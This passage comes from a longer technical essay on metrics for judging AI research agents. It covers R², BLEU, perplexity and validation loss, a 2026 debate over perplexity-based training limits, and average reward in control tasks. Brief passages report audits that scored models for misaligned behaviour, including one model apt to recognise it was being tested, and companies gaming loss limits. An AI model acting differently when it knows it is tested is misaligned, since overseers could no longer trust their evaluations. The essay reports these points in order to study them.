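Chicco, Warrens and Jurman (2021), in *The coefficient of determination R-squared is more informative than SMAPE, MAE, MAPE*, regard this scaling as an advantage. Readers can interpret an R² of 0.8 without further information, whereas a mean squared error of 0.7 could be excellent or terrible. R² also lets researchers compare a study that measures depression from 0 to 100 with one that measures it from 0 to 10. This works if the scales differ only in their units, but if the patients in one study really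 are more varied, the same quality of prediction produces a higher R². The problem doesn't arise on a single dataset, because the spread is fixed. Chicco and colleagues point out that R² then ranks models in the same order as squared error, so an agent working on one task would keep the same edits under either metric.

R² has no lower limit. If the true values are 10, 20 and 30 and a model predicts 30, 20 and 10, its squared errors add up to 800. Predicting the average, 20, every time would give 200, so R² is 1 − 800/200 = −3. A negative score on test data means that the model's predictions were less accurate than predicting the average every time, without using the inputs.

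The highest achievable score is usually unknown, so a low positive R² is hard to interpret. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, in which researchers used a 15-year survey of more than 4,200 families to predict how the children's lives would turn out. On a score much like R², with 0 for predicting the training average, the best of 160 entries reached 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for whether a parent would lose a job. These results could mean that life outcomes are unpredictable, or just that the survey was too small or lacked the right questions. An agent that stalled at 0.23 on such a task might be doing poor research or have reached the limit of the data.

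Because R² squares the errors, a few unusual cases can change it greatly. If a model's error is 10 on each of 100 houses, and their prices have a standard deviation of 40, R² is 0.94. If the error on one house grows to 200, R² drops to 0.69. An outlier can also raise the score. With a standard deviation of 20 and the original errors of 10, R² is 0.75. Adding a mansion worth 1,000 more than the average house, also with an error of 10, raises R² to 0.99. The score rises because the crude rule of predicting the average price is so wrong about the mansion, even though the model is no better at telling ordinary houses apart.

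Squaring also removes the direction of an error. *Comparison of various methods for validity evaluation of QSAR models*, a paper on models that predict the properties of chemicals, warns that this matters for toxicity, where an estimate that is too low is far more dangerous than one that is too high. Some researchers also use the name R-squared for the squared correlation between predictions and true values. If every prediction is exactly 50 too high and the true values have a standard deviation of 20, the squared correlation is a perfect 1, while the formula above gives −5.25. Anyone comparing published R-squared values has to check which quantity the researchers computed.

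A high R² is not evidence that a model's inputs cause the outcome. *A review of model evaluation metrics for machine learning in genetics* notes that R² tends to rise whenever researchers add another input to a model, even if the input doesn't significantly improve it. Scoring on held-out data removes most of this effect, but a model can still predict well from an input that is a result of the outcome. For example, a model can predict house prices very well from property tax bills because the town bases each bill on the house's value, but doubling the tax would not double the price. R² depends only on how well the predictions match the outcomes, so the score is the same whether an input causes the outcome, results from it or merely correlates with it, as stork numbers do with births in Berlin.

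### BLEU

A photograph has many good captions and a sentence has many good translations, so an answer key can't contain them all. In 2002 Papineni and colleagues at IBM proposed *BLEU*, which gives a translation credit for each short run of words that also appears in a human translation, called the *reference*. An *n-gram* is a run of n words, and BLEU uses runs of one to four words. The computation has three parts:

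1. **Clipped precision.** For each n, count the n-grams in the machine's text that also occur in the reference, and divide by the number of n-grams in the machine's text. An n-gram earns credit at most as often as it appears in the reference. Against "the cat sat on the mat", the text "the the the the the the" gets 2/6 for single words, since the reference contains "the" twice. Without clipping it would get 6/6.
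2. **Geometric mean.** Multiply the four precisions and take the fourth root. If any one of them is zero, the result is zero.
3. **Brevity penalty.** If the machine's text has c words and the reference has a larger number r, multiply by exp(1 − r/c). Otherwise multiply by 1. Without this step, "the cat sat on" would score a perfect 1, because every n-gram in it matches. With the penalty it scores 0.61.

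As a single formula, with p₁ to p₄ for the precisions and BP for the brevity penalty:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The table compares two translations with the reference "the cat sat on the mat".

| | "the cat sat on the hat" | "a cat was sitting on the mat" |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 5/6 | 4/7 |
| Two-word runs | 4/5 | 2/6 |
| Three-word runs | 3/4 | 1/5 |
| Four-word runs | 2/3 | 0/4 |
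| Brevity penalty | 1 | 1 |
| BLEU | 0.76 | 0 |

The first translation puts the cat on the wrong object and scores 0.76. The second is a fair paraphrase but scores 0 because it shares no four-word run with the reference. Many programs therefore use *smoothing*, which keeps the precisions above zero. One common version adds 1 to the numerator and denominator of each precision for the longer runs, which raises the paraphrase to 0.36 and the wrong translation to 0.80. Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for whole test sets, where the script adds up the counts over all sentences before dividing, so a score of zero is rare. Extra references also help, because a match with any of them counts.

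Researchers have criticised BLEU almost since it appeared. In 2006 Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn argued that a higher BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation. In an official US evaluation of Arabic-to-English systems in 2005, the system that human judges ranked first came sixth by BLEU. They also showed that the phrases in a long sentence that match the reference translation can often appear in a great many orders without lowering the score.

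BLEU scores usually correlate well with human ratings across a whole group of systems, but *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) showed that this correlation can be misleading for the same reason as the mansion's R². One or two terrible systems, which any metric would rank last, can produce a high correlation even if the metric is poor at separating the good ones. The paper recommended that researchers stop using BLEU as the standard metric and stop drawing conclusions from small differences in any automatic score.

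The criticism had little effect on what researchers did. Marie, Fujita and Rubino examined 769 translation papers published between 2010 and 2020. Nearly 99% of them reported BLEU, and about 74% used no other metric, although researchers had proposed at least 108 alternatives in that time. Many authors also copied scores from earlier papers without checking that they were comparable. Post had shown in 2018 that different ways of splitting text into words could shift BLEU by up to 1.8 points on a scale of 100. The entire gain on the captioning task in MLGym-Bench, from 0.279 to 0.298, is 1.9 points on the same scale. One script scores both sets of captions, so differences in word splitting don't affect that comparison, but the result can't be compared with published captioning scores. Nathani and colleagues also changed the test by removing every image with a person in it.

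Translation researchers have largely moved on from BLEU, at least in their main yearly competition, WMT. According to *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), the organisers' automatic ranking combined several newer metrics and left out BLEU. MetricX, xCOMET and CometKiwi are neural networks that predict a quality score, and GEMBA-ESA prompts a large language model to mark errors and grade the translation. The official ranking is based on human evaluation. *Remedy* (2025) describes the human evaluation methods that WMT used from 2022 to 2024, and treats the one in which professional translators mark and classify each error as the most reliable. Human evaluation remained central in 2026, when *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) compared automatic metrics by how many human ratings they make unnecessary.

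The newer metrics usually agree with people better than BLEU does. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026), MetricX and COMET, an earlier relative of xCOMET, came closest to human judgement, although neither was trained to rate Esperanto. BLEU's agreement with human judgement was close to random for translations from Spanish into Esperanto and moderately good in the other direction.

Neural metrics also have weaknesses, especially in languages with little training text. For English into Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, the correlation between the scores of xCOMET and one version of GEMBA-ESA at WMT25 was about zero, so at least one of them was measuring something other than quality. The organisers added chrF++, a metric similar to BLEU that counts shared runs of characters. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) found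 a similar problem in Fongbe, a language of Benin. Human scores for the three systems ranged from 1.03 to 2.20, but a neural metric called BERTScore gave all of them between 0.83 and 0.88. BLEU agreed with the human judges on the best system for Fongbe, but for Hausa it ranked Claude above GPT-4o, while the judges preferred GPT-4o.

### What the three metrics can answer

Researchers can estimate whether a gain in any of the three metrics is real or due to chance. Accuracy has a formula for its standard error, and for R² and BLEU they can resample the test items at random many times and see how much the score varies. But a real gain in BLEU may not be a gain in quality, because it shows only that overlap with the reference increased.

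Further runs are needed to show whether a gain carries over to other data. The rebuilt test sets give good grounds to expect that a clear improvement in accuracy on one set of images will appear on another, though the scores will change. For R², the safest check is to run both the baseline and the new method on the second dataset, because a difference in spread between the datasets would distort any comparison with the old score. A BLEU gain needs a fresh check for each language and, as the Esperanto results show, for each direction of translation.

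Accuracy, R-squared and BLEU don't measure whether a method is new, and researchers can't identify the cause of a gain from a single score. They can use any of the three metrics to measure results in an ablation, as long as the differences are larger than the noise.

A gain in accuracy matters most when all errors are about equally bad, and a gain in R² matters most when large errors are much worse than small ones. It's harder to name such a use for BLEU, because readers want correct, fluent text, and overlap with one person's wording is only a rough sign of that.

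The case for keeping these metrics is still strong because they are easy to compute and make results comparable across years and laboratories. Hardt counts more than 15,000 papers that report results on CIFAR-10.

Most of all, these scores are hard to dispute. Freiesleben and Zezulka trace the practice of using them to the early decades of artificial intelligence, when researchers kept promising their American military funders more than they could deliver. In 1966, for instance, Minsky and Papert gave a group of students a summer to build a large part of a visual system. The funders had no good way to tell whether such projects were making progress, and in the late 1980s they began to insist on shared data, hidden test items and a fixed score. In 2012, AlexNet, a neural network, beat its rivals on ImageNet by about 11 percentage points. The gap was too large to be explained by sampling error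 or a few bad labels, and within a few years most of the field had switched to neural networks.

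## Perplexity and validation loss

A test of next-token prediction doesn't need people to supply the right answers, because any text already contains them. By contrast, ImageNet needed crowd workers to label its photographs, and BLEU needs people to write reference translations. Researchers score next-token predictions by *cross-entropy loss* or by *perplexity*, which is the same quantity on a different scale. MLGym-Bench uses the loss for its language-modelling task, and autoresearch converts it to bits per byte. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed it in November as a common measure of progress for the whole industry.

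### From probabilities to perplexity

*Parameter Golf*, an entrant's account of a contest to build the best language model, illustrates next-token prediction with the words "The president signed the". A good model gives high probability to "bill" and "order" and almost none to "banana".

The loss on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the next word is "bill" and the model gave it a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. At a probability of 0.01 the loss would be 4.61, and at 1 it would be zero. The unit is the *nat*, which is the equivalent of a bit for natural logarithms. The cross-entropy loss L is the average over all N tokens in the test, and perplexity is its exponential:

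L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

perplexity = e^L

Suppose a test has three tokens, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.01. The losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 4.61, so their mean, L, is 2.23 and the perplexity is 9.3. A model that gave each token a probability of 1 in 9.3 would have the same perplexity. Perplexity is therefore roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, guessing uniformly at random gives a perplexity of 50,000 and a loss of 10.8. A loss of 3.28, the target in Si and colleagues' task, corresponds to a perplexity of about 26.6.

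Percentage gains look larger in perplexity than in loss. A drop in loss from 4.00 to 3.96 is 1%, but perplexity falls from 54.6 to 52.5, or about 4%.

Unlike accuracy, cross-entropy depends on how confident a model is, and its average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies. Suppose "bill" follows a certain phrase 70% of the time and "order" the other 30%. A model that gives them 70% and 30% will have an average loss of 0.61 nats there, while one that gives them 95% and 5% will have a loss of 0.93. Their accuracy is the same, because both rank "bill" first. Confident errors can add a lot to the loss. A token that the model gave a one-in-a-million chance adds 13.8 nats to the total, about as much as twenty tokens given 50% each.

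### Compression and bits per byte

Any model that predicts text can also compress it. Suppose a sender and a receiver have identical copies of a language model. The sender uses short codes for tokens to which the model assigns high probability and longer codes for the rest. The receiver runs its copy on the text decoded so far to work out what each code means. A token with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at a probability of 1/2 and 10 bits at 1/1024. The length of the compressed message is therefore the model's total loss on the original message, converted from nats to bits. For this reason, Pachocki treats training a predictor and training a compressor as the same thing.

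Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in 1948 that there is a limit to this. In modern notation,

L = H + D

where H is the *entropy* of the text, the uncertainty that would remain for a perfect predictor, and D is the extra cost of the model's wrong probabilities. Training can reduce D but not H. Nobody knows H for English or for computer code, so, as with R² on the survey of children's lives, a stalled score may mean a poor model or a limit in the data.

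The number of tokens in a text depends on the *tokenizer*, the program that splits it up, so scores per token are unreliable for comparing models with different tokenizers. A loss of 3.28 nats per token is 3.28/ln 2, or 4.73 bits per token. For a model whose tokens average 4.5 bytes, that is 4.73/4.5 = 1.05 bits per byte of text. For a model whose tokens average 5 bytes, it is only 0.95. The two models have the same loss and perplexity, but the second compresses the text 10% better.

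Conversely, two models can compress text equally well but have different perplexities. Suppose each compresses a million bytes of text to a million bits. One splits the text into 250,000 tokens and uses 4 bits per token, so its perplexity is 2⁴ = 16. The other splits it into 200,000 tokens at 5 bits each, so its perplexity is 32. *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, a set of technical notes, lists this dependence on tokenization as the metric's main weakness, since anyone can lower perplexity just by changing the vocabulary size.

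Bits per byte lets us compare models with different tokenizers on the same text, but it doesn't make scores comparable across languages. UTF-8 uses one byte for an English letter and two for a Russian one, so Russian text carries less information per byte.

### Which text, and who has seen it

Loss also depends on what the model has to predict and how much earlier text it sees. Computer code is full of repeated names and fixed patterns, so a model may have a loss below 1 on code and above 2 on news articles. The first words of a document are the hardest to predict because they have the least text before them, so a scoring script that gives the model more earlier text before each token will usually report a lower loss for the same model.

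Validation loss gives every token equal weight, although some matter far more to a reader. Suppose a model writes a 200-token solution to a mathematics problem, and one token determines whether the answer is right. If the probability of that token rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the average loss falls by ln 9 ÷ 200, or 0.011. Making every token about 1% more probable lowers the loss by the same amount, but readers wouldn't notice the difference. An agent that lowers the loss on web text may have improved the model's reasoning or its prediction of cookie notices, and the average loss doesn't distinguish between the two.

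A model can also do well on a test because the same text was in its training data. If it has memorised 1% of the test tokens, its loss falls by about 1%, which is as large as many of the gains that agents find. Exact copies are easy to remove from training data, but paraphrases, translations and quotations are much harder.

OpenAI guards against contamination by testing on text that nobody outside the company has. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the company tracked GPT-4.5's loss on its own internal code, which it kept out of the training data. Its researchers no longer trusted public benchmarks, because models had seen the questions or close variants of them during training. Private text is a good defence, but outsiders can't repeat the measurement.

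### The case for the metric

Loss is much more sensitive to small improvements than accuracy. Suppose the probability of the right answer to a question rises from 10% to 40%, while a wrong answer stays at 45%. Accuracy doesn't change, because the model still picks the wrong answer, but the loss on that question drops from 2.30 to 0.92. A validation set also contains millions of tokens, so its sampling error is much smaller than that of a benchmark with a few hundred questions. An agent can tell after a short run whether an edit moved the loss by half a percent, if it also checks the variation between seeds.

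Smoothness has the same source. If a task requires ten steps in a row and the model gets each one right with probability q, its chance of finishing is q¹⁰. As q goes from 0.8 to 0.9 to 0.95, the success rate rises from 11% to 35% to 60%, while the loss per step falls from 0.22 to 0.11 to 0.05. A researcher who watched only the success rate would see no progress for a long time and then a sudden jump. In *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, a forum discussion from the years after GPT-3, one commenter explains the smooth loss curve as the average of hundreds or thousands of separate abilities that each arrive fairly abruptly. The commenter doubts that the easiest number to measure is also the only one that matters.

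The best argument for loss is that it's predictable. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues showed that loss falls as a power of model size, data and computing power over many orders of magnitude. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the formula that most people now use as a reference:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of training tokens. Later researchers corrected the constants but kept the form. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or 1.94. Doubling the model's size without adding data lowers the loss by less than 0.02. A 1% drop in loss can therefore match the gain from doubling the model's size, so the small gains that agents report are not necessarily trivial.

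Scaling laws let researchers predict the result of a large training run from smaller ones. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it predicted the model's final loss on internal code from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) still calls loss "an excellent research tool" for such forecasts. Kaplan is now Anthropic's chief science officer and the main critic of Pachocki's proposal.

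It's harder to say how much a given drop in loss helps a user. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* interprets loss using a judge who must decide whether a person or a machine wrote a text. An ideal judge who knows how people write gains, on average, L − H nats of evidence from each token of human text, which is the model's reducible loss. In the example above, if 1.69 is the true entropy, that is 0.25 nats, and the judge needs about 19 tokens to reach odds of 100 to 1. Halving the reducible loss to 0.125 nats doubles the number of tokens needed, so equal ratios of reducible loss have a clear meaning. This doesn't show that they correspond to equal steps in ability, and *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that they needn't, just as equal steps in a person's reaction time needn't be equal steps in intelligence.

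### Equal loss, different models

Two models with the same loss can differ in how useful they are. Hong Liu and colleagues showed this in 2022 with small models that filled in missing words. They trained the models on artificial text, for which the lowest achievable loss can be calculated, and then trained them further on other tasks. Larger models did better on those tasks than smaller ones with the same loss, and models kept improving on them after their loss had stopped falling. Liu and colleagues attributed this to training's drift towards *flat* solutions, in which small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss. Flatness helped on the later tasks but wasn't reflected in the loss.

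Despite this result, loss can be a good guide to the performance of ordinary language models within one family that share the same data and tokenizer. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same data. At equal loss, the models performed about equally well on a dozen tests, whatever their size. On several of these tests, performance rose above chance only once the loss fell below about 2.2. Most of the large disagreements between loss and test performance probably come from comparing models across families, or from changes made to the models after pretraining.

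Companies train language models in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict a huge body of text, and the result is a *base model*. In *post-training*, it learns to follow instructions, reason at length and use tools, increasingly through reinforcement learning. Post-training matters a great deal, but validation loss usually describes only the base model.

In 2025 Jacob Springer and colleagues found that a better base model can produce a worse model after post-training. They applied the same instruction training to versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining. The version trained on 3 trillion tokens scored more than 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, although the extra pretraining had improved the base model. In controlled experiments, they traced the effect to longer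 pretraining making a model's abilities more sensitive to parameter changes, including those made in post-training.

This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues' finding that their models benefited from extra training, but the settings were very different, and both results depend on how well a model tolerates further training. That tolerance is part of a model's value, but validation loss doesn't measure it, so an agent optimising a base model's loss isn't rewarded for preserving it.

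### The November 2026 debate

In an article of November 22, Pachocki went much further than using loss to compare two training scripts, arguing that the intelligence of modern AI comes mainly from compressing a very large body of data and that other techniques mostly harness it. If so, the loss of the base model (Pachocki prefers the term *log-perplexity* for the same number) could measure general progress even when nobody knows which abilities to test for. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the debate, Pachocki also valued loss because it doesn't reach a ceiling as easily as benchmark scores do and because a company can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

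OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its models on a fixed set of its own code. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that produced major mathematical results. If these values are in nats, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities to appear between about 0.70 and 0.68, but did not know which ones. He proposed that developers agree on limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

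METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, responded two days later with *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which fitted a line with one bend to the released data. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The ratio depends on how the line is fitted, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten.

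The ratio is large partly because the old rate was so low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that pretraining had hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a forum post, argued that METR should have treated a delay as the default explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then two years of accumulated research paid off at once in the spring of 2026. On this reading the bend is real, but a forecast that extends the steep part would mistake a company catching up for a lasting change of pace. I find it hard to choose between the two

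 from OpenAI's numbers alone. Anthropic's own loss curve, published on December 4, lends some support to gw. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's graph was an artefact, since the test consisted of code and recent models train on more code. Mowshowitz doubted this but noted that OpenAI had admitted to having little held-out data. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort the graph if it doesn't correct for the change.

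#### Objections to a shared limit

Mowshowitz welcomed the data but had two main objections to the metric. The metric covers only pretraining, so it misses "at least half the picture", and differences in tokenizers, training methods and data make it hard to compare companies. Mowshowitz thought the second problem tolerable at first, because the trend in loss within one family of models is already informative.

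Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, gave an example of the tokenizer problem. Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so their perplexity per token is lower, and a common limit that ignored this difference would stop Anthropic first. Several OpenAI employees replied that this was not yet a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference was easy. They were right about the adjustment, since dividing the loss by bytes instead of tokens would correct most of the difference. Using the same test text is harder when each company's best test is its own private code.

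In the comments on that post, Zach Stein-Perlman objected that a company could easily raise its perplexity while barely hurting the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim thought perplexity was harder to game than most alternatives, but agreed that a company could trivially sabotage its score on a given dataset. This objection applies much more to limits than to research agents. A company under a limit wants its loss to look worse, which is easy because there are many ways to predict badly. A research agent that wants its loss to look better can only do so by predicting the text better, provided the data, tokenizer and scoring code are fixed and the test text stays out of training.

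Kaplan's December 4 reply accompanied the first publication of Anthropic's loss curve. The table lists some of the figures, as reported by 机器之心. The ability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| Model | Base-model loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
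| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's losses come from different data and are in different units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. The ability scores also aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration.

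From GPT-4o to o3, the ability score rose by 22 points, mainly because of large-scale reinforcement learning, while the loss hardly changed. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3's ability score was 12 points higher. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's summary that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound.

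The second drawback Kaplan raised was that companies would have an incentive to distort their reported pretraining loss. A company could change how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining, or train with a different objective, and report a worse loss without harming the final product. Customers don't choose models by their pretraining loss, so the company would lose almost nothing by doing this. To report a worse ECI score, it would have to sell a worse model or lie about the score.

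The third was that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards smaller base models and heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, scores for misaligned behaviour fell as the base models got stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan called this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most likely of the four to recognise it was being tested. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of finished models, including ECI.

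#### How much progress does loss miss?

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, put a number on the part of progress that happens outside pretraining. The study covers 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 with *open weights*, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's log-perplexity on text newer than any of the models' training data, corrected for tokenizers, and fitted a linear formula:

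ECI = a + b × (log-perplexity) + c × (release date)

The coefficient c, the yearly gain in ability for models with equally good base models, came to 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so c is 52% of their gain (interval 35% to 75%). If the result applied to the leading companies, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

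Ivanov doubts that it transfers so neatly, because companies under such a limit would put all their effort into post-training. The formula fits well (R² = 0.90), but it has three coefficients for only 19 models, and the date term absorbs everything that changed over those 18 months. The study does help answer Ord's objection, because the results were much the same on code, web text and a mixture of other material. Code therefore isn't obviously a misleading test, at least for open-weight models.

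OpenAI's loss started falling much faster in early 2026, but neither ECI nor METR's index of capabilities shows a bend at that point. Techkoll describes a possible explanation from a METR research note of December 5. Loss measures only how well a base model predicts one token at a time, while both indices also depend on how well a model uses many output tokens, for instance to reason for pages before answering. If progress in long reasoning drove the indices before 2026 and better pretraining drove them afterwards, the indices could rise steadily while the loss curve bent. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and nobody has yet separated the two contributions.

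### From a short run to a large model

Everyone in this debate agrees that loss is informative about large models. The evidence for that gives little support to the claim that matters for research agents, which is that a small drop in loss after a short run is a research finding. OpenAI's published models range in loss from 0.99 to 0.73 and differ in size, data, architecture and almost everything else, whereas an agent's edit may lower the loss by 0.01 in a model that trains for five minutes. A measure can rank models correctly over a wide range and still be a poor guide to small differences, as happened with BLEU when researchers removed the worst systems from the comparison.

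A five-minute training run favors changes that speed up early learning, even if they would lead to a worse final result in a longer run. It also uses too little data to reveal problems that appear late in training, and some instabilities occur only in large models.

A real gain in a short run can disappear as computing power increases. Suppose the reducible part of the baseline's loss is C^−0.10, where C is the computing power relative to the agent's short run, and the agent's edit changes this to 0.97 × C^−0.09. At C = 1 the edit lowers the reducible loss by 3%, and repeated runs with new seeds will confirm it. But the edited version's loss falls slightly more slowly as C grows, so the two are equal at about C = 21, and at C = 100 the edited version's reducible loss is 1.6% higher.

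#### What has carried over

Scaling laws predict how well one training method will perform with more computing power, but an agent needs to know whether the gap between two methods will last. Researchers have directly tested whether such gaps last, with mixed results.

The most encouraging case is Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan and others developed in 2024 in a public contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible. *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT*, a summary of an analysis of that contest, describes Muon as a breakthrough. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that in larger runs Muon needed only about half as much computing power as AdamW, the standard optimizer. It then used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, compared with 124 million for the contest model. To make Muon work at larger scale, Moonshot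 had to add weight decay, which keeps parameters from growing too large, and adjust the size of the updates. For Kimi K2 it also had to stop some internal values from growing uncontrollably, a problem that there was no reason to expect from the small model's results.

Muon is also a memorable success. The same summary warns that the contest's public record is subject to survivorship bias because it contains only the ideas that worked, and that a 124-million-parameter model is very different from a frontier model.

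Systematic comparisons are less encouraging. In 2021 Sharan Narang and colleagues reimplemented many published changes to the *transformer*, the standard language-model architecture, in one shared codebase and found that most brought no meaningful improvement. In 2022 Yi Tay and colleagues compared ten architectures across a range of sizes and found that the best at one size was often not the best at another. In 2025 Kaiyue Wen and colleagues carefully tuned and compared optimizers, including Muon. The best were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Some of the larger speed-ups in earlier papers had come from poorly tuned baselines.

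The last result is especially relevant to agents. The real advantage remained at 1.2 billion parameters, so a ranking based on the small models would have been correct, but it had shrunk by three quarters. Loss on small models can rank two methods correctly, at least up to some scale, and still greatly overstate the better one's advantage in larger models.

Ian Magnusson and colleagues measured how often the ranking of training datasets stays the same as models get larger. They trained models on 25 different collections of text and compared their performance on standard tests. The ranking at 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better of two collections at 1 billion in about 80% of comparisons. That is accurate enough to help decide what to try next, but it still means about one comparison in five would be wrong after a fairly modest increase in size.

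Agents mostly find better hyperparameters, but the best values often depend on model size. The best learning rate for a small model is usually too high for a much wider one. In 2022 Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues worked out how to rescale a network's starting weights and learning rates so that the best settings stay nearly the same as it grows wider. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters, copied the settings to one with 6.7 billion, and beat the published results of a GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model. They also had a theory of why the settings should transfer, which an agent lacks when it keeps an edit because the metric improved.

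The agent may also discard an edit that helps only in large models, because it will look useless in a short run. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, suggests that much progress in AI may depend on such methods, which would limit what anyone can discover without ever larger training runs. Davidson also notes some evidence against this: METR saw no bottleneck ahead for AI research. An agent confined to five-minute experiments, though, would face the limit from the start.

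Karpathy tried the agent's 20 changes at two model sizes, but it takes a third size to show whether a gain is shrinking. In the numerical example, the edit's advantage would be 3% in the original run, 1.6% with four times the computing power and 0.3% with sixteen times. That decline is a clear reason not to use the edit in a large model. The two extra runs use as much computing power as twenty short ones. An agent that runs a hundred experiments in a night could spend a second night testing the baseline and its four best edits this way.

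## Average reward in control tasks and games

In a control task or a game, every move changes what happens next, so nobody can write down the right answers in advance. Instead, the scoring script lets a program play and adds up its points. Six of the 13 tasks in MLGym-Bench are scored this way.

### Reward and return

A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action in each situation. After each action, the simulator (or *environment*) gives the policy a number called the *reward*, until the attempt, or *episode*, ends. The *return* is the total reward from one episode of T steps:

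G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Returns vary because starting positions and other events are partly random, so researchers report the average over many episodes. *Position* (Jordan, White and colleagues, 2024) defines return more generally, multiplying a reward that arrives after t steps by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at most 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward of 100 that arrives after 200 steps adds only about 13. Training algorithms usually discount this way, which favours policies that get their rewards early, but most benchmarks report the plain sum.

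For the three control tasks in MLGym-Bench, the research agent starts with a working version of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It submits several policies trained with preset seeds. The evaluation script runs them in environments with various seeds and averages the results, so the score averages over random variation in both training and evaluation.

In Mountain Car, the engine is too weak to drive straight up the hill, so the car must rock back and forth to gain speed. Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car Continuous* gives the reward as 100 for reaching the top, minus 0.1 times the square of the force at each step. Force ranges from −1 to 1, and an episode lasts at most 999 steps. The best score in MLGym-Bench, 96.3, therefore means that the car nearly always reached the top and lost about 4 points for the force it used. The baseline's 33.8 is harder to interpret. Perhaps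 every policy reached the top but lost about 66 points for force, or perhaps a third of them reached it efficiently and the rest stood still, which scores 0. Training can favor standing still, since a policy that applies force but never reaches the top can lose almost 100 points.

GPT-4o's best attempt scored −216, which is worse than the score from applying full force for 999 steps. This is probably because the penalty applies to the force a policy outputs, before the simulator limits it to the permitted range.

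The other two control tasks have simpler rewards. In the standard MetaMaze, the player earns 10 points for each visit to the goal and then restarts from a random square, so the best average return of 48.6 amounts to nearly five visits per episode. Breakout gives one point per brick. Its wall has 30 bricks and reappears once cleared, so a score of 71 means clearing it more than twice.

For the three games, the research agent writes a strategy as a short program. The script plays it against an opponent's program and reports the average reward.

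### Variation between training runs

Average return varies more between seeds than most of the metrics in earlier sections, because a policy produces its own training data. When the goal is to reach a hilltop, a policy that gets there early by luck can learn from that success, while an identical policy that never gets there can learn only from the penalties for its attempts.

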